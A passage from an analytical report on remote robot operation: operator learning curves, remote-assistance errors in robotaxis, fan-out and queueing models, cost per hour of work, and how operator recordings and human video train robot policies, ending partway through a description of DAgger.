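One reason is that no amount of practice makes the motors faster. Researchers therefore often add a constant:

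Tₙ = A + B × n^(−b)

A is the time that practice cannot remove, and B is the extra time that it can reduce. VR operators seem to have come close to A by their third attempt, while operators using camera feeds were still improving. Three attempts are too few to estimate A reliably, and everyone had about ten minutes of training, including a practice run, before the first recorded attempt.

Harder controls take longer to learn. In the eye-surgery experiment, the time difference between using the robot and working by hand shrank by about 27 seconds with each attempt and was still shrinking after four. The surgeons and trainees also improved steeply with the robot, even though practice no longer made them faster by hand, so their manual skill had not fully prepared them for it.

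Experience with the manual job may help more with difficult tasks than with simple ones. *Transfer of open and laparoscopic skills to robotic surgery* reviews a study in which surgeons experienced in open surgery scored 80% on a simple robotic exercise and beginners scored 78%. The gap widened as the exercises became harder. A second study in the review found no such advantage, and the beginners beat the experts at threading a ring. For simple robot work, an employer may therefore lose little by hiring people who have never done the job by hand, as the delivery-robot employer in Davao does.

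How people practise also affects what they learn. *Effect of Performance Feedback Timing on Motor Learning* (2025) found that beginners learned a surgical task better when error signals came during the movement rather than afterwards. Physical guidance, however, can hinder learning. In *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification* (2024), 38 beginners trained on a virtual surgical robot for five days. Those whose controls had guided them along the correct path did worst on the last day, when the guidance was off, although guidance seemed to help people who had started with large errors. An assistant like the one Zhou and colleagues built might therefore raise output immediately but leave operators less skilled when it is switched off, a possibility they did not test.

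Some of the improvement lasts after training ends. *How Surgeons Master Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports a study in which people used a surgical robot to guide a ring along a curved rail without touching it. The researchers varied the shape of the rail and the motion scaling ratio, which sets how far the instrument moves when the hand moves a given distance. In a later retention test, people were faster than in their first block of training, took a shorter path, hit the rail less and dropped the ring less often, but they did not rotate the instrument any less.

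This comparison shows that people kept some of what they had learned. Measuring how much they forgot would require comparing the retention test with the end of training. The researchers also built a mathematical model of a learner that estimates the scaling ratio, makes a movement and updates its estimate from the result. Its corrections resembled the participants' corrections more closely than those of simpler models did. An operator who switches between robots with different ratios might therefore need to adjust each time, even if the task stays the same.

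### Errors of judgement on the road

An operator can also respond quickly and be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, describes such a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way correctly stopped before any other vehicle did.

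Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, the agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The investigators are still investigating the cause and have not said what the agent could see.

The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so neither a link across the Pacific nor foreign staff explains the mistake. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and that Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025. In the January incident, though, the software had stopped the car, which moved again because of the agent's answer.

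In July 2025, a safety monitor in a Tesla robotaxi in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator took over and drove the car "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence". Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* quotes this from Tesla's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a robotaxi into a temporary construction barricade. ArenaEV gives the speeds as 8 miles per hour in the first crash and 9 in the second.

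A third collision happened in Houston, after a car stopped at the end of a dead-end street. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, the remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Tesla listed the driver as "Remote" in the report, which it had not done for the earlier two crashes. In all three, the operator hit a fixed object at low speed, which suggests that operators had trouble judging the car's position through its cameras. The reports do not establish this cause, and delay could have contributed.

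Nobody outside Tesla and Waymo can calculate an error rate from these three collisions, because the companies do not disclose how often their vehicles need help. Tesla also kept the descriptions of its crashes confidential until 2026, when it released 17 of them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most. Even a high error rate would not prove that people drive worse than the software, because operators take over mainly in situations the software could not handle.

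## How many robots one operator can serve and what an hour of work costs

People operating robot arms did household chores at about an eighth of the speed they managed with their own hands. An operator that slow can still be worth hiring if the robot needs help only occasionally. The cost of the work then depends on how many robots share each operator.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots one person can run at once the fan-out (FO):

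FO = (NT + IE) ÷ IE

Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly how long a person then needs to get it going again. If each robot works alone for 24 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can serve 25 robots, which is a fan-out of 25. Under direct control, NT is close to zero, so the fan-out is about one.

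A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. A slower robot can go longer without help, so slowing it down raises the fan-out without increasing output. Interaction effort also grows as an operator takes on more robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest measuring fan-out directly, by adding robots until total output stops rising.

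Estimates from measured times vary widely with the task. *FleetScape* (2026) applied a version of the formula to inspection drones that each needed their pilot about once every 263 seconds, and estimated that one pilot could handle about ten drones. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed one robot arm on four tasks. The arm needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work with a test tube, but only 21 seconds in 2,472 with a disk. At those rates, ten arms would keep one operator busy 31% of the time on the test tube task and 8.5% on the disk task.

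These are averages, and they ignore the time a robot spends waiting for someone to attend to it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time, WT:

FO = NT ÷ (IE + WT) + 1

If the robot in the first example waits one minute for each minute of help, its fan-out drops from 25 to 13. In a simulation where people supervised four military drones, accounting for waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% when the drones were highly automated. A robot that raises an alarm when it is stuck should avoid part of this loss, but it may still have to queue for help.

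### What happens when robots call at random

The simplest model of a queue has one operator, calls that arrive at random, and many short calls mixed with a few long ones. If λ is the number of calls per second and s is the average length of a call in seconds, the operator is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, and a call waits W seconds on average:

ρ = λ × s  and  W = ρ × s ÷ (1 − ρ)

When an operator is busy half the time, callers wait for about the length of one call. The wait rises to 2.3 call lengths when the operator is busy 70% of the time, and to nine at 90%. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends keeping repair robots in space busy no more than 60 to 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite a similar limit for people, whose performance gets significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time.

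The Manila office shows how much the number of robots one operator can serve depends on the number and length of calls. If its reported 4% failure rate refers to working time, 50 robots would keep two operators fully busy, and a third would be needed to keep each operator busy less than 70% of the time.

If it refers to items, 50 robots that each need 40 rescues a day make 2,000 calls a day, or one every 43 seconds. If each call takes 30 seconds, one operator is busy 69% of the time and a call waits 68 seconds on average. If each call takes 60 seconds, calls arrive faster than the operator can handle them, and the queue grows without limit.

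The sources suggest that the rate at which robots need help is counted per item rather than by time. NVIDIA, whose chips the robots use, says the system restocks beverages automatically more than 98% of the time and describes the exceptions as misplaced or toppled drinks, which sounds like a success rate per drink. The South China Morning Post gives the same 98% as the share of time the robots work without help, which is more ambiguous. Counting by item also makes more economic sense. If a robot ran around the clock and needed help 4% of that time, it would take up 58 minutes of an operator's day, although it might save the shop only an hour of work.

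Operators can serve far more robots if they share one queue. For c operators, the average wait is

W = P × s ÷ (c − a)

where a = λ × s is the number of operators the calls would keep busy on average. P is the chance that everyone is busy when a call arrives, which the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres, gives as

P = X ÷ (X + the sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to c − 1), with X = (aᶜ/c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

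Suppose 300 shop robots make 12,000 calls a day and each call takes 30 seconds. If six operators each answer only their own 50 robots, the wait is 68 seconds. Letting any free operator answer any robot cuts the wait to about 5 seconds, with the same six operators and the same number of calls.

Astro probably has more people on duty than that, about 14 if all its staff are operators. They could handle 60-second calls and be busy only 60% of the time. The spare capacity would help when many shops restock at once, since twice the usual number of 30-second calls would overload six operators but not 14.

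Waiting for human help can also cancel the benefit of adding robots. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated hospital robots that sometimes needed help from staff. Adjusted for hospital size, this help rose from about 29 minutes a day with one robot to nearly 100 with four. Every robot fleet made more deliveries late than the human porters did alone. With two robots, the share of late deliveries rose by only 0.37 percentage points overall, but by 0.82 points for urgent requests.

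### When many robots call at once

The queue formulas assume that each robot needs help independently of the others. This assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. By about 5 p.m., requests were far above their usual number, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

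Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It has since added a way to tell its cars when an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests to remote agents. This should help more than hiring extra agents, who would have little to do on a normal day.

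The same problem would be much larger if every car were self-driving. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States under normal conditions. If an emergency left 147,000 cars needing a remote driver at once, there would be almost eight cars for each operator.

Some systems turn each request for help into a batch of jobs. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses a method in which a car simulates several things that might happen next and sends them to many operators at once. Sending more scenarios, or giving the same one to several people, makes the advice safer but requires more staff. The paper still concludes that a shared support centre is much more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

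### Ratios in practice

Companies count robots per operator in different ways. The table gives the ratios that companies or reporters have published, and one from a simulation.

| Robots | What the person does | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis, 2026 | Answers questions from the car | About 43 |
| Pony.ai robotaxis, early 2025 | Remote assistance | 20, with a goal of 30 by the end of that year |
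| Baidu robotaxis, at the start of paid driverless service | Monitors the cars | 2–3 |
| Kiwibot delivery robots, 2019 | Marks points on the route | Up to 3 |
| Plus One Robotics warehouse arms | Chooses which parcel to pick | Up to 50 |
| Telexistence shop robots, 2025 | Monitors and rescues | Up to 50 reported; about 21 from staffing |
| Lorries, simulated | Drives remotely | About 1.7 |

Pony.ai's figures come from Human Progress, which quotes an industry newsletter. Baidu's come from Brad Ideas' *Baidu starts paid robotaxi service in China*. The Plus One figure is the company's marketing claim. There is no good recent figure for delivery robots because the companies with large fleets do not publish one.

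Waymo's figure of 43 vehicles per agent is its 3,000 vehicles divided by its 70 agents on duty, so it includes parked cars. Mileage gives a better idea of the load. Waymo reports 4 million miles and 400,000 rides a week, or about 340 miles and 34 rides for every hour an agent is on duty. If the cars average 15 miles per hour, about 23 are moving for each agent on duty. These figures don't show how busy the agents are, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey could not get any company to reveal how often its cars need help.

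The ratio is not fixed either. Zoox told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service if the staff have too much to do. A firm with a high ratio may therefore be turning away passengers at busy times.

The lorry figure is low because an operator can drive only one vehicle at a time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remote drivers who switched to another lorry while the first was between trips. In one scenario, this allowed 125 remote drivers to replace 250 drivers. Delays rose steeply when there were fewer than 0.6 drivers per lorry.

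Operators who give advice can sometimes handle more than one vehicle at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested ways of guiding automated cars past roadworks and found that participants were more satisfied with two simultaneous requests than with one. They were alert and rested, however, so the result may not hold at the end of a shift.

### The cost of an hour's work

A robot hour is worth less than a human hour if the robot is slower. The cost of getting as much done as a worker on site does in an hour is

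cost = (wage ÷ robots per operator + robot + link + on-site upkeep) ÷ relative speed

with everything in the brackets in dollars per hour. Relative speed here also covers any time the robot works alone.

At $300 a month, a Manila operator earns about $1.70 an hour, compared with Japan's average minimum wage of about $7.50. Telexistence does not publish its other costs, so the following are assumptions: a $20,000 robot that lasts three years, $2,000 a year for upkeep and $600 a year for the link. These non-wage costs come to $4.63 an hour if the robot works 2,000 hours a year, and $1.54 if it works 6,000.

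| Arrangement | Relative speed | Robot hours a year | Cost with a Manila operator | Cost with a Japanese operator on minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot per operator | 0.13 | 2,000 | $49 | $93 |
| One robot per operator | 0.5 | 2,000 | $12.70 | $24.30 |
| One robot per operator | 0.5 | 6,000 | $6.50 | $18.10 |
| 20 robots per operator | 0.5 | 2,000 | $9.40 | $10.00 |
| 20 robots per operator | 0.5 | 6,000 | $3.30 | $3.80 |
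| 20 robots per operator | 1 | 2,000 | $4.70 | $5.00 |

The first row uses the relative speed that experienced operators reached on household chores. Direct control at that speed costs more than six times the Japanese minimum wage. It would still cost about $36 an hour if the operator worked for nothing, so low wages alone cannot make a robot this slow competitive with minimum-wage labour. At half the speed of a person, one-to-one control from Manila costs less than the minimum wage only if the robot works more than about 12.5 hours a day, every day of the year.

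When one operator serves 20 robots, the operator's location has little effect on cost. Moving the job from Japan to Manila saves between 30 and 60 cents per hour of equivalent work, and almost all of the remaining cost depends on the robot's price and speed. At Manila wages and 2,000 hours a year, a robot with its own operator costs more than the operator's labour if its price is above about $10,000. With 20 robots per operator, that threshold is about $500.

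A shop robot is harder to justify on cost because it replaces only one to three hours of human work a day. At the minimum wage, that work would cost $230 to $680 a month. The South China Morning Post reports that FamilyMart pays a single monthly fee for the robot's labour, its maintenance and the remote staff, but does not give the amount.

If Astro pays all 60 of its staff $300 a month, their wages come to about $60 per robot per month. At Japan's minimum wage, they would come to about $260, which is more than a robot saves if it replaces only an hour of work a day. Offshoring matters here because 60 people is a lot of staff for 300 robots that each do so little work.

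Even with Manila wages, and on the same assumptions about upkeep and the link, a robot that replaced three hours of work a day could cost at most about $14,700. If it replaced only one hour, it would lose money even if the robot were free. The wage figures leave out Astro's office, equipment and profit, which would lower the limit. A shop that cannot find anyone at the minimum wage could justify paying more for the robot.

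### Whether one-to-one control can scale

Robot executives often judge a business by the number of robots per operator. Wang Haojun of Pony.ai named fleet size and the remote-assistance ratio as the keys to large-scale operation, Longport reports. A company with one operator per robot must hire another person for every robot it sells, so its labour cost per robot doesn't fall as it grows. The cost table supports this argument for ordinary work, though the robot's speed is at least as serious an obstacle as the operator's wage.

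The argument is weaker where sending a person is very expensive or impossible. NASA's 2021 price for astronaut time was $130,000 an hour, so a robot on the space station that took ten times as long would still be cheaper if the robot and its whole ground team cost less than $13,000 an hour. In a hot cell or a landslide zone, the alternative to using a robot is to leave the work undone or put someone in danger.

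Assigning one operator to each robot can therefore be viable in surgery, nuclear work or subsea repair, but these fields need few operators and choose them for skill. The number of robots per operator matters most in jobs like shelf-stacking, where a low-paid worker on site could do the work instead. Even in those jobs, some robot makers may accept a loss on one-to-one control because the recordings can train their robots to need less help.

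## Using operators to record demonstrations for robot learning

A recording of someone working through a robot can be worth more than the work itself. Experienced operators did household chores so slowly that an hour of direct control produced about a dollar's worth of labour, valued at Japan's minimum wage. In China, a usable hour of recordings from a real robot sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan (roughly $75 to $150), according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026). Buyers use the recordings to train policies, mostly by behaviour cloning.

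### How behaviour cloning works

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in demonstrations. While the operator works, a computer saves an observation paired with an action many times a second. The observation includes the camera pictures, the angle of each joint and how far the gripper is open. The action is the operator's command at that moment, such as a new position for the robot's hand. At 20 pairs a second, a 24-second demonstration provides 480 examples.

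During training, the policy receives each observation oₜ and predicts an action. Software compares the prediction with the operator's action aₜ and adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to reduce the average error, known as the loss:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ‖π_θ(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here π_θ is the policy and N is the number of examples. If the operator moved the gripper 10 millimetres and the policy predicts 7, that example adds 9 to the sum.

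The loss measures only how closely a policy copies the demonstrations, so the policy learns bad habits along with good ones. Zhengzheng, a data collector in Beijing, sometimes closed the gripper on empty air without noticing. The trained robot's gripper then twitched in the same way, according to 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, a set of interviews from October 2026.

Training a robot to minimise average error causes problems when people do a task in different ways. If half of the operators reach round the left of a bottle and half round the right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is a path through the middle, which knocks the bottle over. A diffusion policy avoids this by starting from a random movement and refining it in steps until it resembles one of the demonstrations.

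Small errors also build up. If the gripper drifts slightly to the left, the camera image no longer matches any demonstration, so the next prediction is worse and the gripper drifts further. Developers reduce this by having the policy predict a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. At 50 commands a second, a 20-second task needs 1,000 predictions, but only ten if each covers two seconds. Chunks also help the robot get past pauses in the demonstrations. An operator who hesitates for a second produces 50 examples of doing nothing, and a policy that predicts one step at a time may copy them and stay still indefinitely.

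In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues at Stanford used ALOHA, their two-armed robot, to test policies that predict actions in chunks. The average success rate rose from 1% when the policy predicted one action at a time to 44% when it predicted 100. But a robot partway through a chunk doesn't react if a bottle slips, so many systems make a new prediction before the old chunk runs out.

A long-distance link can make demonstrations worse training data. The operator responds to a delayed picture, so if the software pairs each command with the robot's current view, the policy learns to react late. This is one reason to record demonstrations with the operator beside the robot.

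### Ways to record

Leader arms, such as GELLO, are small copies of the robot's arm. A complete ALOHA set, including the robot arms, costs about $20,000. A VR headset or a phone costs at most about $500, but the robot is extra. All of these methods record commands that a robot has carried out, so the policy never has to learn a movement the robot cannot make.

Demonstrations recorded with leader arms, which the operator moves by hand to control the robot, capture force only indirectly. When an ALOHA operator presses down on a lid, the lid stops the robot's arm, but the leader arm goes a few millimetres further, and the robot's motors push harder as the gap between the two positions grows. A policy trained on the leader arm's positions can learn to press by aiming below the surface. The standard leader arms give the operator no force feedback.

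A person can record demonstrations without a robot by doing the task with a hand-held gripper. In the best-known design, UMI (universal manipulation interface), the gripper has a camera attached. The person can feel contact through the handle, but the camera does not measure it. The recording also shows only where the gripper went, and a robot's arm may be unable to follow that path.

A person wearing a head camera works with bare hands instead of a gripper, and software estimates the position of each finger from the video. 易 describes a seamstress who feels whether the cloth is straight and adjusts her pressure as she sews. Her head camera records her hand movements but very little of the pressure or the feel of the cloth, so a robot could train on thousands of hours of this video and still be unable to sew a garment.

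| Method | Equipment | Price per usable hour | What the recording lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader arms | About $20,000 for ALOHA, with robot | $75–150 | Touch; most direct measurement of force |
| VR or phone, real robot | Up to $500, plus the robot | $75–150 | Touch; most direct measurement of force |
| Phone, simulated robot | Up to $500, plus a server | No market price | Real friction and contact |
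| Hand-held gripper | Gripper and camera | $15–45 | Force, unless the gripper has sensors; the robot's joint movements |
| Head camera | Camera | $15–45 | Force, touch, exact finger positions and robot commands |

易's prices, from November 2026, group all recordings from real robots into one category and all portable recordings into another. At these prices, an hour of teleoperation costs three to five times as much as an hour of video. The gap per completed task is much wider, because people did household chores seven to eleven times as fast by hand as through a robot.

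### Where the money goes

Collectors receive a small part of the price. One 22-year-old in Shanxi earned 120 yuan (about $18) for an eight-hour day shift wearing a headset and holding a gripper in each hand. The employer required at least three usable hours per shift, so the pay came to at most about $6 per usable hour. A collector in Guangzhou started at 100 yuan a day and typically produced three or four usable hours. Neither job required controlling a real robot.

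Much of the rest pays for equipment, checking and mistakes. A team leader in Jiangsu told 钛媒体 that one wrong setting had made several hundred hours of recordings worthless. Some of the team had also quit because the headsets made them dizzy.

Processing footage can cost more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports an unnamed expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. The total is well above the 100 to 300 yuan for which 易 says portable recordings sell, so the estimate probably applies to footage with detailed labels made for one customer. Such footage is also hard to resell. A buyer who needs precise hand movements may save much less by using cheap video than its price suggests.

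### Crowdsourcing from RoboTurk to COBALT

Phones made it possible to collect demonstrations from people far away. RoboTurk, which Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2018, let people steer a simulated robot arm by moving an iPhone. Remote workers recorded about 137 hours, including more than 2,200 successful demonstrations. In 2019 the team connected real arms to the platform, and 54 people recorded 111 hours.

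Mandlekar also worked on COBALT, the platform whose user study found phones about as good as VR headsets. RoboTurk needed a separate machine for each user, whereas COBALT runs several simulations on one graphics chip. Agarwal and colleagues used COBALT to collect demonstrations from more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries over five days. The full dataset has 7,510 demonstrations totalling 50.6 hours. It includes 764 from the user study, so the crowd contributed the other 6,746, or about 44 hours.

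Agarwal and colleagues estimate that computing costs $1.92 per thousand demonstrations when four people share a chip and each makes 120 demonstrations an hour. Paying the four people at the Manila operators' rate would add about $14 per thousand.

The team discarded recordings in which the robot took an unusually long path, then trained policies with four methods. Each policy had 50 attempts at its task.

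| Task | Demonstrations | Average length (s) | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1,294 | 5.5 | 100% |
| Pour | 1,026 | 17 | 68% |
| Stack | 1,112 | 19 | 60% |
| Clean-up | 1,023 | 24 | 94% |
| Assembly | 1,007 | 26 | 50% |
| Kitchen | 1,284 | 48 | 12% |

The kitchen task had the most hours of data and the worst result. Its demonstrations were also the longest, which gave errors more time to build up, although the clean-up task shows that length is not the only factor. The 68% for pouring is inflated because that policy received the exact positions of the objects from the simulator. Without those positions, the best policy poured successfully 54% of the time.

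All of the crowdsourced work was in simulation. When Agarwal and colleagues tried real arms, experts made the demonstrations with a phone connected over a local network. A policy trained on 98 of these demonstrations lifted an object in 13 of 25 attempts. COBALT therefore shows that strangers in many countries can quickly produce useful simulated demonstrations, but it gives little evidence that they could do the same with real robots over the internet. RoboTurk's 2019 work is a closer precedent for that.

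### Data centres in China

The largest known teleoperation efforts put the operators and robots in the same building. China Daily (2025) reported that AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, had hundreds of people using VR headsets and hand controllers to teach robots chores at a 4,000-square-metre site. Local governments have built many more such sites. eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* counts more than 40 state-backed centres by the end of 2025. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) puts the number in the dozens and describes a Shanghai start-up whose workers wear exoskeletons as well as headsets.

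A state-funded centre in Wuhan covers up to 12,000 square metres and has mock kitchens and bedrooms where graduates use humanoids to serve buns and fold clothes. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) puts its cost at 200 million yuan ($29 million). A centre in Beijing has full-scale replicas of 16 work settings, according to the Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that each robot there has its own trainer. The centres therefore have the labour costs of one-to-one control, but no customer pays for the chores.

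Recording demonstrations takes many people because each skill requires so much repetition. A robot-hand maker told Digital Today (*China steps up humanoid robot job training to prepare deployment in factories*) that one new skill takes more than 10,000 training repetitions on average. Recording 10,000 demonstrations of 24 seconds each would take about 67 hours and cost $5,000 to $10,000 at market prices. Some instructors repeat the same movements for eight hours a day.

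Some robot makers told Yicai Global that suppliers' data was inconsistent in quality and that collection sites lacked the complexity of real factories (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026). A mock kitchen can have real pans and bowls, but its designers have to think of everything that might go wrong.

Real mistakes occur in Telexistence's shops, so nobody has to design them. Telexistence shares its recordings with Physical Intelligence and has agreed to build datasets with Seven-Eleven Japan, which has more than 20,000 stores. The datasets will help train a humanoid called Astra, which Telexistence and Seven-Eleven Japan hope to put in stores in 2029. Telexistence also sells made-to-order recordings, but these come from a separate "Motion Data Factory". It has not said that it sells recordings of the Manila operators.

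### People who film themselves

Companies can hire people abroad to film chores more easily than to operate robots, because workers can record first and upload later. Figure, an American humanoid maker, launched an app called Index in August 2026 that pays people to film housework. By October it had 37.5 million clips and users in 112 countries, 易 reports. Gig workers also film chores for a company called Micro1, MIT Technology Review reported in April 2026. Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers for first-person video, says its customers include three frontier AI labs (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

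Chinese companies can find enough people in China. The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of recordings in two years from 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people, Rest of World reports. This averages about 17 hours each, or about five shifts at the usual output, so most participants would not be doing it as a job.

Rest of World also interviewed Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties who films her housework for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour, about twice what an Astro operator earns in Manila. Others film while doing their normal jobs. The seamstress's factory pays her an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a camera while she sews.

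Advertised pay rates can be misleading. Staff at Mifeng, a Chinese data company, promoted its app with a rate of 45 yuan an hour, but the base rate is 20 yuan and workers get the full bonus only if they work long days. Yi (易), who used the app, filmed about 30 minutes of tasks such as wiping tables. A little over 20 minutes was accepted, which earned Yi less than 10 yuan, while renting the camera cost at least 19 yuan a day.

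### How performance grows with data

Human video has helped robots in tests by NVIDIA, which develops the GR00T family of robot models. In 2025, one of these models handled unfamiliar objects successfully 15% of the time. After further training that included videos of people using those same objects, it succeeded 55% of the time, according to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5*.

A project called EgoScale then trained a model for a robot hand on 20,854 hours of first-person video. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes three stages of training. The model trained first on the video, then on about 50 hours of people working with gloves and wrist cameras placed like the robot's, plus about 4 hours of robot data, and finally on the particular task. NVIDIA (2026) used more than 20,000 hours of human video for its next model, GR00T N1.7, and announced a "dexterity scaling law",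 under which more human data predictably improves the robot.

The trend in EgoScale is log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in hours brings about the same gain:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

The constant b is the gain from each tenfold increase in hours, and a is the formula's value at one hour. If going from 2,000 to 20,000 hours added 10 points, the next 10 points would take another 180,000 hours. Nobody knows how far the trend continues. The robot hand in EgoScale had 22 joint movements, much like a human hand, so a simple two-fingered gripper might gain less.

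NVIDIA released GR00T 2 in November 2026 (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). The model predicts what the cameras will see next as well as how the robot should move, so it can learn from video that contains no robot commands. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), also by 易, lists its training data as about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. When NVIDIA increased the human video from none to the full amount, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. Progress gives credit for half-finished tasks, so the robot probably completed a smaller share of them.

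This comparison leaves out cost. At market prices, the money for 403,000 hours of video could instead buy roughly 80,000 to 120,000 hours of teleoperation, several times what NVIDIA used. The experiment shows that adding video helps, but not whether video is the best way to spend the money.

Training data needs variety as well as hours. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that playing one video 100,000 times adds almost no useful information. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested the effect of variety by training a household robot on data from different numbers of places. With data from about 100 places, the robot did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a version trained in that home. Employers also require variety. The collector in Shanxi had to fold T-shirts, skirts and coats in different rooms.

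### Whether video will displace paid teleoperation

GR00T 2 provides the best evidence that a robot can learn a new task from a few demonstrations. In 50 tasks that were new to the robot, the model succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% of the time with five per task. Recording all five took less than three minutes, so a collector who produces three and a half usable hours in a shift could cover about 70 such tasks. COBALT's policies used hundreds of demonstrations per task and mostly did worse, though they were trained from scratch and on different tasks.

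Robots have learned some tasks without teleoperated demonstrations of those tasks. One robot learned from watching people line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper, and it succeeded 65% of the time. Another was trained on recordings made with a hand-held gripper and succeeded in assembling a toy truck 60% of the time. *HumanScale* (2026) claims more broadly, in its subtitle, that human video can outperform real-robot data for the first stage of training.

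However, every one of these systems with published details still used robot data. GR00T 2 needs some general recordings of the target robot's movements to adapt to its body. A 65% success rate is also too low for most paid work, and the force and touch data missing from video matter most in jobs such as sewing or fitting parts together. Fujian government (2026) reports that industry experts consider teleoperation and motion-capture recordings the sector's scarcest resource. The province is promoting its own robot industry, but prices support this view, since buyers would not pay three to five times as much for teleoperation if video worked as well.

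Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World in 2026 that there was not yet enough evidence that either method could produce robots able to work in arbitrary environments. GR00T 2 came out later and weakens this objection more for new tasks than for new places.

There are also alternatives to both kinds of recording. Docca reports that NVIDIA and its partners now train robots in simulation to align gears and connect cables. General-purpose AI models can also control robots. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a robot test called RoboLab-120, but it took 18.56 seconds per decision, compared with about 0.12 seconds for the fast version of GR00T 2.

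Video is likely to replace repetitive teleoperation first, such as folding the same towel thousands of times in a data-collection centre. Demand should last longer for operators who can record delicate contact, adapt a model to a new robot or demonstrate a task that nobody has filmed, though this work needs more skill and fewer people. The Manila operators are in a different position because their rescues already keep the shelves stocked, and recording them adds almost no cost.

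## Learning from operator interventions and the falling human share

When a robot knocks over a can and an operator in Manila takes control to pick it up, the recording shows how to recover from the robot's mistake. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such recoveries because skilled operators seldom knock things over. Recordings of these interventions can therefore teach a policy to recover from its own mistakes. The robot should then need less help, so the human share, meaning here the fraction of its working time that a person handles, should fall.

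### Why small errors grow

A policy trained by behaviour cloning drifts away from its demonstrations as small errors build up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's in situations the expert would reach. Because T is squared, a task twice as long can have four times the extra cost.

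The limit is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Suppose each action depends on the one before, so that one error makes every later action wrong until a second error cancels it. With an error rate of 0.1%, a policy makes 4.7 wrong actions on average in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. If errors did not spread, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Errors do less harm in most robot tasks, since a gripper can be slightly off centre and still hold a bottle. Action chunks also help by reducing T.

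### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It lets the policy make mistakes during training and collects the right response to each one:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and software trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, and software records the situations it gets into.
3. The person gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
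4. Software adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
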